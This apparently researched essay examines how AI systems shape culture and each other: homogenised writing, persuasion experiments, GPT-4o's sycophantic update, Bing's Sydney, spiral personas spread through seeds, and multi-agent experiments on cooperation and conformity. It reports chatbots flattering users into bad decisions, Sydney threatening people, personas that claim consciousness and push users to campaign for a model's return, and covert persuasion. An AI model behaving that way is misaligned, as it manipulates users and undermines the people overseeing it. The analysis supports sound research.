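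Values also differ from strategies and words in ways that affect how they could spread. A strategy in a game has a visible payoff, but a view about marriage or privacy seldom does, so people can't choose it by looking at a score. People can pick up words without noticing because few care whether they say "mug" or "cup". They care more about their values and often notice when somebody argues against them.

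Liapis and Panagopoulos collect several studies of how AI affects people's writing. Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI-generated ideas made people's stories more alike, though readers rated them as more creative. In Padmakumar and He's study, people who wrote with a chatbot-style model produced less varied content. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

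Homogenisation of this kind could weaken selection between groups. Two countries where 60 and 40 per cent of people approve of a practice have an F_ST of 0.04. If people in both countries took a fifth of their views from the same source, and its views were midway between theirs, approval would become 58 and 42 per cent and F_ST would fall to about 0.026. To spread, a costly practice would then need to bring the group a benefit of 38 times its cost, up from 24.

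No study has shown that AI has this effect on values. People who accept a chatbot's phrasing to finish a task may keep their own views, just as a writer can submit a text containing "delve" and never say the word. But when Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a model set up to favour one side of a debate, the model changed both the arguments people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with a chatbot shifted people's opinions even when the chatbot had no instructions to persuade them.

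### Persuasion that people notice and persuasion that they don't

Chatbots that openly try to persuade are very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared them with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that, across nearly 20,000 conversations, the chatbots moved people's views about 5 points further than the human experts did.

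This persuasion seems to work mainly by giving reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI that could offer relevant facts and counterarguments, but was not told to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments had much less effect. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. People in the picture game, by contrast, took up the chatbot's words without being given a reason and mostly without noticing.

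If opinions spread in the same unnoticed way, a chatbot that repeatedly slipped arguments into ordinary conversations should change people's minds. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of those groups then each had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

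Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy by assigning people to persuasive conversations that chatbots can't force on users in daily life.

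This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can quickly and secretly reverse its users' political views. But the small effect could be due to low exposure as well as resistance. The chatbot argued only when the topic arose, and people may seldom discuss economic policy while asking for help with an email. Participants in the picture game, by contrast, encountered each of the chatbot's chosen words four times in 12 rounds.

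Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI's persuasive power has not shown up outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks that the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Both discuss deliberate persuasion, whereas value drift happens without anyone campaigning for it. Searching for a campaign would not have revealed the rise of "delve", for example.

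### What eight weeks can't show about decades

The 1-point result is consistent with very different long-term effects. If every eight weeks of chatbot use added another point, opinion would move by 6.5 points in a year. If half of the accumulated shift faded every eight weeks, the total would never exceed 2 points. Researchers would need to measure the same people repeatedly over a much longer period to distinguish these cases. Existing follow-ups are short. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, for example, found that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days.

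A drift that matters over decades could also be too slow for an experiment to detect. If the three groups in the eight-week study were equally large, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. If an AI system moved some value by 0.01 standard deviations every eight weeks and none of this faded, the total after ten years would be 0.65, nearly twice the effect of the openly persuasive conversation. A simple comparison would need about 157,000 people in each group to have 80 per cent power to detect the change over a single eight-week period.

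Experiments on individuals also leave out how people influence one another. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one highly connected source always used the same word, and the word spread to people who had no direct contact with that source. In an experiment, such people could end up in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect too small. People in comparison groups also read AI-written text in daily life. By late 2024, according to figures that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, people had used AI to help write about 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 per cent in corporate ones.

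*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between short experiments and long-term evolution as an open question, and proposes fitting evolutionary models to data from experiments and real life. But prediction may also become harder as AI spreads. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) points out that researchers increasingly describe a culture using the same models that take part in it, so a forecast based on today's culture misses the changes those models cause.

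The podcast study had advantages that a similar study of values would lack. For about 18 months most users were talking to a single model that used certain words unusually often, and researchers could count those words in old and new recordings. People now use many different models, and a change in what they think is right is harder to measure than a change in how often they say "delve".

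## Chatbot personalities that users and training data preserve

People and chatbots influence each other. Users' ratings help determine how the next version of a chatbot behaves, and chatbot answers that users post online may become training data for other models. Some chatbot behaviours that nobody designed have persisted in these ways.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

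OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' ratings contributed to this. After training a model on a large body of text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score the model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

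Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If ratings have a weight of w and the main signal 1 − w, training favours flattery when

0.3w > 0.1(1 − w)

or w > 0.25. Let w start at 0.15, and let three separate changes each raise it by 0.04. Any two of them bring it to only 0.23, so candid answers still score higher. All three bring it to 0.27, and training begins to favour flattery.

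The model did well on OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests of behaviour, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, because a small trial suggested that users liked it. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so, as with publication counts, the measure that shaped the behaviour also made it look successful.

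By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday.

According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had intended to make the default personality more intuitive. Its published guidelines discouraged flattery. Users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down were judging one answer. Neither OpenAI nor these users intended to create a chatbot that would encourage bad decisions, although OpenAI chose to train on the ratings and to launch despite its testers' doubts.

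The company promised to test for flattery before launches, to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch even when trial results look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The last change would reduce only the flattery that users grow tired of.

### Sydney

Users and journalists had already preserved a very different personality. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that sometimes called itself Sydney, argued with people and threatened them. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that Sydney was an old codename from early tests. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) suggest that the personality arose by accident from a long and strange system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), probably combined with imperfect training and badly chosen settings for generating text.

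People shared the conversations with Sydney that startled them. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gathered screenshots in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, and newspapers reported on other conversations. The newsletter Stratechery reported that repeating other people's prompts never seemed to work. The public record therefore probably made Sydney look more consistently hostile than it was. If one conversation in 1,000 were hostile, and people were 500 times as likely to post a hostile conversation as an ordinary one, about a third of the posted conversations would be hostile.

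Microsoft curbed the behaviour within weeks, but the posts and articles stayed online and entered the training data of later models. Milička and Bednářová collected examples of what those models had learned by having 12 models write 4,536 fables, many about relations between humans and AI. For a third of the fables, the only system prompt was "You are Sydney", so the models had to supply the rest of the character from their training. Another third used Bing's original system prompt, and the rest had no system prompt.

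Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases seems to have survived. In Bing, it was probably a fault caused by the text-generation settings. Claude 4.5 Sonnet doesn't have that fault, but it wrote similar runs of short parallel sentences when told to be Sydney, so later models may have learned a malfunction as part of the character's style. However, Milička and Bednářová give examples without counting how often the trait appears with and without the name Sydney, and chatbots may write this way for other reasons.

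The models also didn't always take on the character. Given Bing's original prompt, Claude 3 Opus declined to write 59 of 126 fables. Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified itself as Claude and then wrote the story anyway.

People shared records of Sydney's behaviour partly because it was startling. But the fables show only that models can play Sydney on request, much as a novelist can imitate Sherlock Holmes. They don't show that the character appears unprompted.

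### Glue on pizza

A similar loop can form without any retraining. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from an old joke on a discussion forum. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, reports that it reappeared after the press ridiculed it, this time with a citation to a Business Insider article about the mistake.

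Google's *AI Overviews* explains that the feature bases its answers on top web results, not only on what the model learned in training. New articles could therefore affect its answers as soon as the search engine found them. Few other pages discuss how much glue to put on pizza, so reports of the error dominated the results. Android Authority reported that even an ordinary search excerpt, which doesn't use generative AI, displayed "an eighth of a cup" from a news story.

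The journalists wanted to expose the error, and Google wanted accurate answers. Google responded by limiting its use of satire and forum posts and by showing fewer overviews for nonsensical questions. Filtering out jokes doesn't fully solve the problem, because a serious article that corrects a mistake also has to repeat it.

### Spiral personas

In 2025 some users began helping chatbot personalities to continue. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes personas (characters that a chatbot keeps up) that claimed to be self-aware and talked constantly about spirals and recursion. Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the full pattern before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. The rise began weeks before the flattering update, so that update can't have started it. Lopez suspects an earlier update, from 27 March.

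Many of these users posted "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made "spores", files that describe a particular persona so that it can continue in a new chat or a different model. Some published long manifestos, often saying they wanted to get the ideas into the training data of future models. In a later article, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), Lopez estimates that about 30 per cent of cases led to a project, such as a website, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights.

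OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025. Many users grieved as if a friend or partner had died, and OpenAI brought the model back after a few days of protest. An OpenAI employee wrote that many of the messages asking for its return had clearly been written by GPT-4o. But people who relied on the model for their writing would probably have used it to complain too, so showing that the personas drove the campaign would require the conversations in which users decided to join it.

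### The claim that the patterns are parasites

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user while leading them to do things that produce more such personas. The harm might be a false belief, a manic state or an addiction to the chatbot. The word doesn't imply intent, since parasites such as tapeworms don't plan what they do. Lopez also reports harmless and even helpful cases, but believes most do some harm.

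Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the underlying pattern of text and ideas is what reproduces, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A kind and sincere persona could therefore belong to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. Douglas also predicts that the harm will vary with how the pattern spreads. A pattern that lasts through a long private relationship depends on the user continuing to function, so it should be fairly mild. One that spreads through public posts depends on the user only until they have posted enough, and one that spreads through training data only until they have uploaded the text.

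If this is right, different strains should develop for different routes. Douglas proposed checking in late 2026, and would count continued uniformity as evidence against strong selection. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, but this check would require a systematic survey of many online communities.

That method was good for discovering the phenomenon but can't show how common it is. Lopez cites 190 million daily ChatGPT users, so 1,000 public cases would be about five per million, but nobody knows how many people kept their personas private. The 30 per cent who started projects may also be unrepresentative, because people who post about a persona are easier to find. If only one affected user in 100 posted publicly, and none of the others started a project, the true share would be 0.3 per cent.

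Lopez names heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether these are more common among affected users than among others who post in the same forums.

The parasite hypothesis also requires that variants differ in ways they pass on. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the expected kind of persona. But Lopez was the only judge of the results and does not report how often similar conversations would produce such a persona without a seed. A commenter on Lopez's post suggested a comparison with prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion transmits little information because the other protein could already misfold, and a seed might likewise trigger something the model was already prone to do. Lopez's observations support this, since most cases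 seemed to start without a seed and GPT-4o needed little encouragement to talk about spirals.

A better test would start fresh chats from ten seeds and ask people who hadn't seen the seeds to match each persona to its source. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, and a much higher score would show that seeds transmit particular features. People could probably match personas to spores well, because spores describe a persona in detail. But most people make spores for their own use, which continues one persona without producing more.

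There is even less evidence on whether some variants spread more than others. Showing that would require counts of how often people copied each seed, which Lopez doesn't provide. The evidence that the pattern affects its own spread is somewhat better, since the texts contain requests for publicity and some users provide it. But fans of a television series also build websites and recruit friends, so the question is whether these users do so more than other enthusiasts.

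### User demand, company design and shared training data

The commenter nostalgebraist objected that the parasite comparison leaves out what users believe. Someone who thinks a chatbot is a suffering being has an obvious reason to post its appeals. It would explain just as little to describe Christianity as a text that infects people and not mention that Christians believe it. Another commenter replied that how the pattern spreads doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are true. Nostalgebraist agreed that truth may not matter, but pointed out that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing what persuades people to pass them on. This resembles Sober's complaint that models of cultural evolution take people's preferences as given.

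Flattery could also produce strange beliefs without any seeds. United Nations University describes a model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion by talking to an agreeable chatbot. In a simplified version, a user gives an idea a 10 per cent chance of being right. The user assumes that the chatbot endorses 80 per cent of right ideas and 40 per cent of wrong ones, so each endorsement doubles the odds. After five endorsements, which the user treats as independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78 per cent, although it should have stayed at 10 per cent if the chatbot endorses everything.

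The main explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Effect of using a different seed | Effect of withdrawing GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading text | A recognisably different persona | Seeds keep producing cases in other models |
| User demand | Little, if users want the same thing | Users look for similar personas elsewhere |
| Company design | Little | New cases mostly stop |
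| Shared training data | Little | The same themes can still appear in other models |

Cases were concentrated in GPT-4o, which suggests that the way OpenAI trained and updated the model contributed to them. Lopez reports that about half of the tracked accounts have stopped posting about spirals since August 2025, and one reader of *Persona Parasitology* wrote that the end of GPT-4o seemed to have ended new cases at scale. But the model's withdrawal in August 2025 was not a clean test, because OpenAI soon restored it. Lopez also found some new cases afterward, and users had already moved personas to Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek.

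Shared training data best explains why the themes recur. Another commenter on Lopez's post had recorded language models writing about recursion, dreams and the void since well before 2025. Anthropic found that conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards mysticism, sometimes with spiral emojis. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn from their initial training text to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them. On this view, GPT-4o's spiral personas could have come from characters it had already learned.

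These explanations can all be partly true. Most likely, training data supplied the themes, OpenAI's updates made GPT-4o more likely to express them, and users who believed in the personas spread the resulting texts. The parasite hypothesis would add something if particular texts spread further than the models' tendencies and the users' beliefs can explain, but nobody has measured whether they do.

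### Experiments and countermeasures in 2026

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) has since shown in laboratory experiments that self-spreading ideas can pass through a series of AI systems. The researchers repeatedly altered such ideas and kept the versions that spread best. Many of the resulting ideas changed as each system reworded them, usually towards versions that the models accepted more readily. Some kept spreading after losing most of their original content, an example of cultural attraction. Others stayed much the same because the systems copied the text exactly.

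So heritable variation and selection are possible in this setting, but the researchers did much of the selecting themselves. Language about consciousness, persistence and resonance also kept appearing, largely regardless of what an idea was about. The spiral personas talk in a similar way, which supports the view that models share a tendency towards these themes.

Models varied widely in how susceptible they were, and a short warning in a system's instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence of great success. They did not study human users, who have their own reasons for keeping a persona going.

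Developers can also change what future models learn from. Lopez and Douglas both recommend removing spiral texts from training data. But Douglas expects this to favour subtler versions that filters miss, and thinks that limiting chatbots' memory, or how readily they adopt user-defined personas, might work better. Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data.

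Writing about the problem may add to it, as the articles about glue did. For years, a commenter on Lopez's post kept many of their notes on such personas in images that search engines couldn't read, to avoid reinforcing the pattern. They stopped doing this once the phenomenon became widely known.

Newer models may also help some users leave a persona. CivAI quotes a person who believed for six months that a ChatGPT persona might be conscious, until Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged the persona's claims. When the user asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real, ChatGPT said it had been trying to please them. Lopez thinks this answer was probably another attempt to please, so we can't learn from it what produced the persona.

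## Norms among AI agents that learn from each other

The spiral personas depended on people to carry them from one chatbot to another. AI agents, which are models set up to do tasks with little supervision, can also learn from each other directly, because one agent's text can become part of another's instructions. Since 2024, researchers have run several experiments to examine whether populations of these agents develop norms that nobody chose for them.

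### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game about giving. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents pair up as donor and recipient, and each agent switches roles in the next round. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives. If nobody gives, everyone finishes with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, each recipient has 30 units after the first round, and that amount doubles in every later round to reach 61,440. Half the agents finish with that amount and half with nothing, for an average of 30,720.

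A donor does best by keeping everything, unless giving is rewarded later. No two agents meet twice, so any reward has to come from a third agent who knows how the donor behaved. Each donor therefore sees what the recipient last gave, what that recipient's partner gave in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

Suppose donors help only recipients with a good record. In theory, this rule resists free riders if qb > c, where q is the chance of knowing the recipient's record, b the benefit of a gift and c its cost. With b = 2c, donors need to know the record more than half the time. But agents who give to everybody do equally well as long as there are no free riders. If these agents become common, free riders can return, which is the problem of second-order free riding again.

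Before playing, each agent writes its strategy in one sentence. The six agents with the most resources survive to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and write modified versions. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, and ran the whole experiment five times with each of three models.

Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose weakly and unreliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. In the examples Vallinder and Hughes print, the opening gift rises from 40 per cent of an agent's resources in the first generation to 62 per cent in the tenth with Claude, and falls from 20 per cent to 6 per cent with GPT-4o. Only three of the five Claude runs succeeded. First-generation agents gave 50 to 54 per cent on average in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and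 Hughes suspect that cooperation can't get started below some threshold, but even if starting values had no effect, the three successful runs would have the three highest values one time in ten.

In another version, donors could also punish recipients by spending some amount to take away twice as much from them. Claude populations, which already tended to cooperate, did better with this option, though they used it in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer, and GPT-4o populations hardly changed.

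The strategies varied, new agents learned from old ones, and some strategies lasted longer than others, so the conditions for cultural evolution hold. But it isn't clear that selection caused the rise in cooperation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation might have risen among the Claude agents even if the survivors had been chosen at random. That rise would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. Vallinder and Hughes left this possibility for later work.

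### Texts that converge as models rewrite them

Language models change texts in consistent directions as they pass them on. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text written by a person, gave the model's version to a fresh copy of the same model, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and told the models to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

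If texts that start out very different end up alike, the process has an attractor, a state towards which repeated rewriting leads. To measure this, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

final = I + s × initial

The slope s is the fraction of the difference between starting texts that survives, so when s is near 0 the starting text hardly matters. The attractor is the value that the line leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s). With I = 0.08 and s = 0.2, the attractor is 0.1. A text with a toxicity of 0.9 would end at 0.26, and a text with none would end at 0.08.

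Toxicity had stronger attractors than length did. The open-ended instructions also produced stronger attraction than rephrasing, presumably because they left the model more freedom. Texts at later steps often differed significantly from texts after one step, so testing only single answers can fail to show how texts will change over many steps. For example, if each rewriting makes a rude text polite 20 per cent of the time and a polite text rude 2 per cent of the time, 80 per cent of rude texts are still rude after one step, but after 50 steps only about 9 per cent of all texts are rude, regardless of how many were rude at first.

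A related theory, iterated learning, predicts that a chain of learners drifts towards what they already expect. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes this as drift away from the evidence and attributes it to each learner seeing only its predecessor's output. Language models have some expectations that resemble people's. Vallinder and Hughes cite a study by Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield in which chains of models, like chains of people, favoured social and negative information.

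### Whether attraction replaces selection

The anthropologist Dan Sperber used cultural attraction to criticise the whole comparison with natural selection. He argues that people usually reconstruct an idea from evidence of what another person thinks, using their own knowledge and expectations, rather than copy it. If many minds reconstruct a story in the same way, it can stay stable for centuries although nobody copies it accurately. The way minds work then explains the stability, and selection among copies adds little to the explanation.

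Boyd and Richerson accept that learners reconstruct, but reply that selection can operate at the same time. A 2002 model by Henrich and Boyd supports them. When a population has several strong attractors, reconstruction quickly moves everyone close to one of them. After that, reconstruction changes little, and even a weak preference for one variant can determine which spreads. Suppose rewriting turned every story into either a comedy or a tragedy. Attraction would explain why only two kinds exist, but if readers then passed on comedies slightly more often, with a content bias of 0.05, comedies would go from 10 to 90 per cent of stories in about 88 rounds.

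AI agents make it easier to measure how much each process contributes in a given case, because researchers can switch selection off. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, with populations of 20 agents based on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The model wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

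In both markets, agents earned 100 units for any answer. In one, they paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer, and in the other they paid 1 unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. A third condition had no money, and each round the researchers replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
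|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

With random replacement, accuracy rose by 29 points. Ten runs are too few to rule out chance, but if the rise is real, rewriting by itself tends to make prompts more careful. It could then account for up to about half of the 57-point rise in the first market. In the second market, selection worked against careful prompts and outweighed the effect of rewriting. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round, so prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" took over. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Attraction and selection seem to have operated together here, as Boyd and Richerson said they could.

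In the second market, nobody charged for accuracy or wanted it to fall. Accuracy fell because the model calculates better when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. The agents couldn't have been gaming the rule, since they had no memory and nobody told them about payments or bankruptcy. The result benefited whoever was paying for the tokens, but it would have been useless to anyone who needed the answers.

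Pilgrim and colleagues did not study cooperation, so their work doesn't settle what happened in the donor game. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) examined how models judge donors in a similar game. In most model families, newer versions judged by norms that support more cooperation than those of earlier versions. But the judgements of nearly all the models also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested. The shift in norms came with new model versions, so it isn't evidence that agents learned better norms from each other.

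### Naming conventions and committed minorities

Some norms only require that everyone does the same thing. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) studies these norms with a naming game. Two agents picked at random from a population of 24 each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five interactions, and its instructions don't mention the wider population.

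Whole populations still settled on one letter. Populations of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 15 rounds, and those of the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. This fits the second sense of "without anyone intending it", since each agent's instructions concerned only its own score against one partner.

The populations favoured some letters even where single agents had no detectable preference. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents without any history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from an even split. But they reacted unevenly to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent that had played the letters in the opposite order returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56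 per cent of the time overall, and from then on successful matches reinforced the lead.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. Among the AI agents, it ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 70B, or one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2 70B. Overturning a letter that the model's populations tended to avoid took fewer committed agents. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned such a letter without any committed agents.

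Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known result. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game and predicted rapid agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the model was describing a two-player game. If each pair had kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would not have agreed. Memorisation also can't easily explain why small minorities could overturn a convention. The reply is convincing about the group-wide outcome, but the agents' uneven reactions to failure may still come from training.

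In a later study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues replaced the letters with 11 pairs of socially loaded words. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create a preference where there was none. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

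The result also became more predictable as groups grew. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of three agreed on "African" in 60 per cent of runs, groups of 10 in 72 per cent, groups of 100 in 98 per cent and groups of 1,000 in practically all. Chance in the first few choices can decide the outcome in a small group, just as random drift can eliminate a song in a small village. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test on a few agents can therefore give the wrong idea of what thousands will do.

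### Following the majority

AI agents that can see every other agent's opinion tend to follow the majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it all the others' opinions and asked it to choose again. Their study first appeared as a preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). In August 2026, news reports on the study said that up to 1,000 AI agents could reach a consensus, compared with 150 to 200 people.

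Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that a 60–40 split gives m = 0.2. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. With β = 2, an agent that sees a 60–40 split joins the majority 69 per cent of the time. That is more than 60, so the majority grows, as it does under conformist transmission. With β = 0.5 the figure is 55 per cent and the majority shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1.

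Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force, β. Even when everyone agrees, each agent has a probability of about e⁻²ᵝ of straying from the majority. In a group of N agents, fewer than one is expected to stray if β is above half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the majority force also weakened as groups grew, until they could no longer agree beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents. The "up to 1,000" in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* therefore reflects the largest group tested, not a limit on agreement.

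The comparison with people is loose. The human figure, Dunbar's number, is an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, and no group of people performed this task. The agents also received a complete list of opinions, which people in a large group rarely have.

Agents may also follow a majority against their own leaning. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reported that the same mechanism can lead models to adopt unsafe values. The study apparently behind this, by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, covered nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions in groups of 50. It adds a term h for the model's own bias:

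P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. If the group starts evenly split, an agent chooses the opinion it leans towards 69 per cent of the time, and the group soon adopts that opinion. But if 95 per cent of the group starts with the other opinion, an agent does so only 6 per cent of the time, and the group keeps the other opinion. With β = 2, this can happen for any bias below about 0.27. This is the same result as in the earlier example, where an old practice survives although everyone prefers a new one.

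In experiments with Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" moved to self-identification. When 90 per cent of a group started with biological sex classification, nearly all runs stayed there. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" always returned to renewable energy. Gemma groups could become trapped, as with the gender pair, on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT.

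"Misalignment" in this study means that a group holds the opinion its members lean against. That opinion need not be unsafe or contrary to human values. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues write that small numbers of hostile agents can permanently change a group's opinion, but in their main example this took 35 stubborn agents alongside 50 ordinary ones.

Conformity also depends on what the majority supports. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), models often switched to the majority's word when it was close in meaning to their own, but almost never when it was distant in meaning. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) cites findings that models revise their answers more readily when they are less confident. A population may therefore drift in small steps to a large change that its agents would have refused to make all at once, though neither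 study tested this.

### What the experiments leave out

Each population in the donor, naming and majority experiments consisted of copies of a single model. The agents differed because of chance in how the model generates text and because of what each had seen. Copies share the same biases, which makes agreement easier and means that a consensus of 50 agents is weak evidence that they are right. Mixed populations could behave differently, because biases vary between models. In the naming game, groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

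Selection between groups would require groups that stay different. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024) describes a simulated online society of 33,299 chatbots in which communities formed around a shared language and, among the English-speaking bots, around similar posts. Such clustering could preserve differences between groups, but the study examined who grouped with whom, not whether norms spread.

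The researchers also decided what counted as success. In the donor game they kept the richest half of the agents, and in the arithmetic markets they removed the bankrupt ones. Vallinder and Hughes defend the donor game's rule as a simplified picture of users who drop agents that do badly. This is reasonable, but users may judge agents by price, speed or flattery, and each of these could favour different norms. Vallinder and Hughes also note that cooperation among agents isn't always good for people, because agents that represent competing firms could cooperate to keep prices high. In the naming and majority experiments, no agents were removed or replaced, and the agents' responses to each other determined which variants spread.

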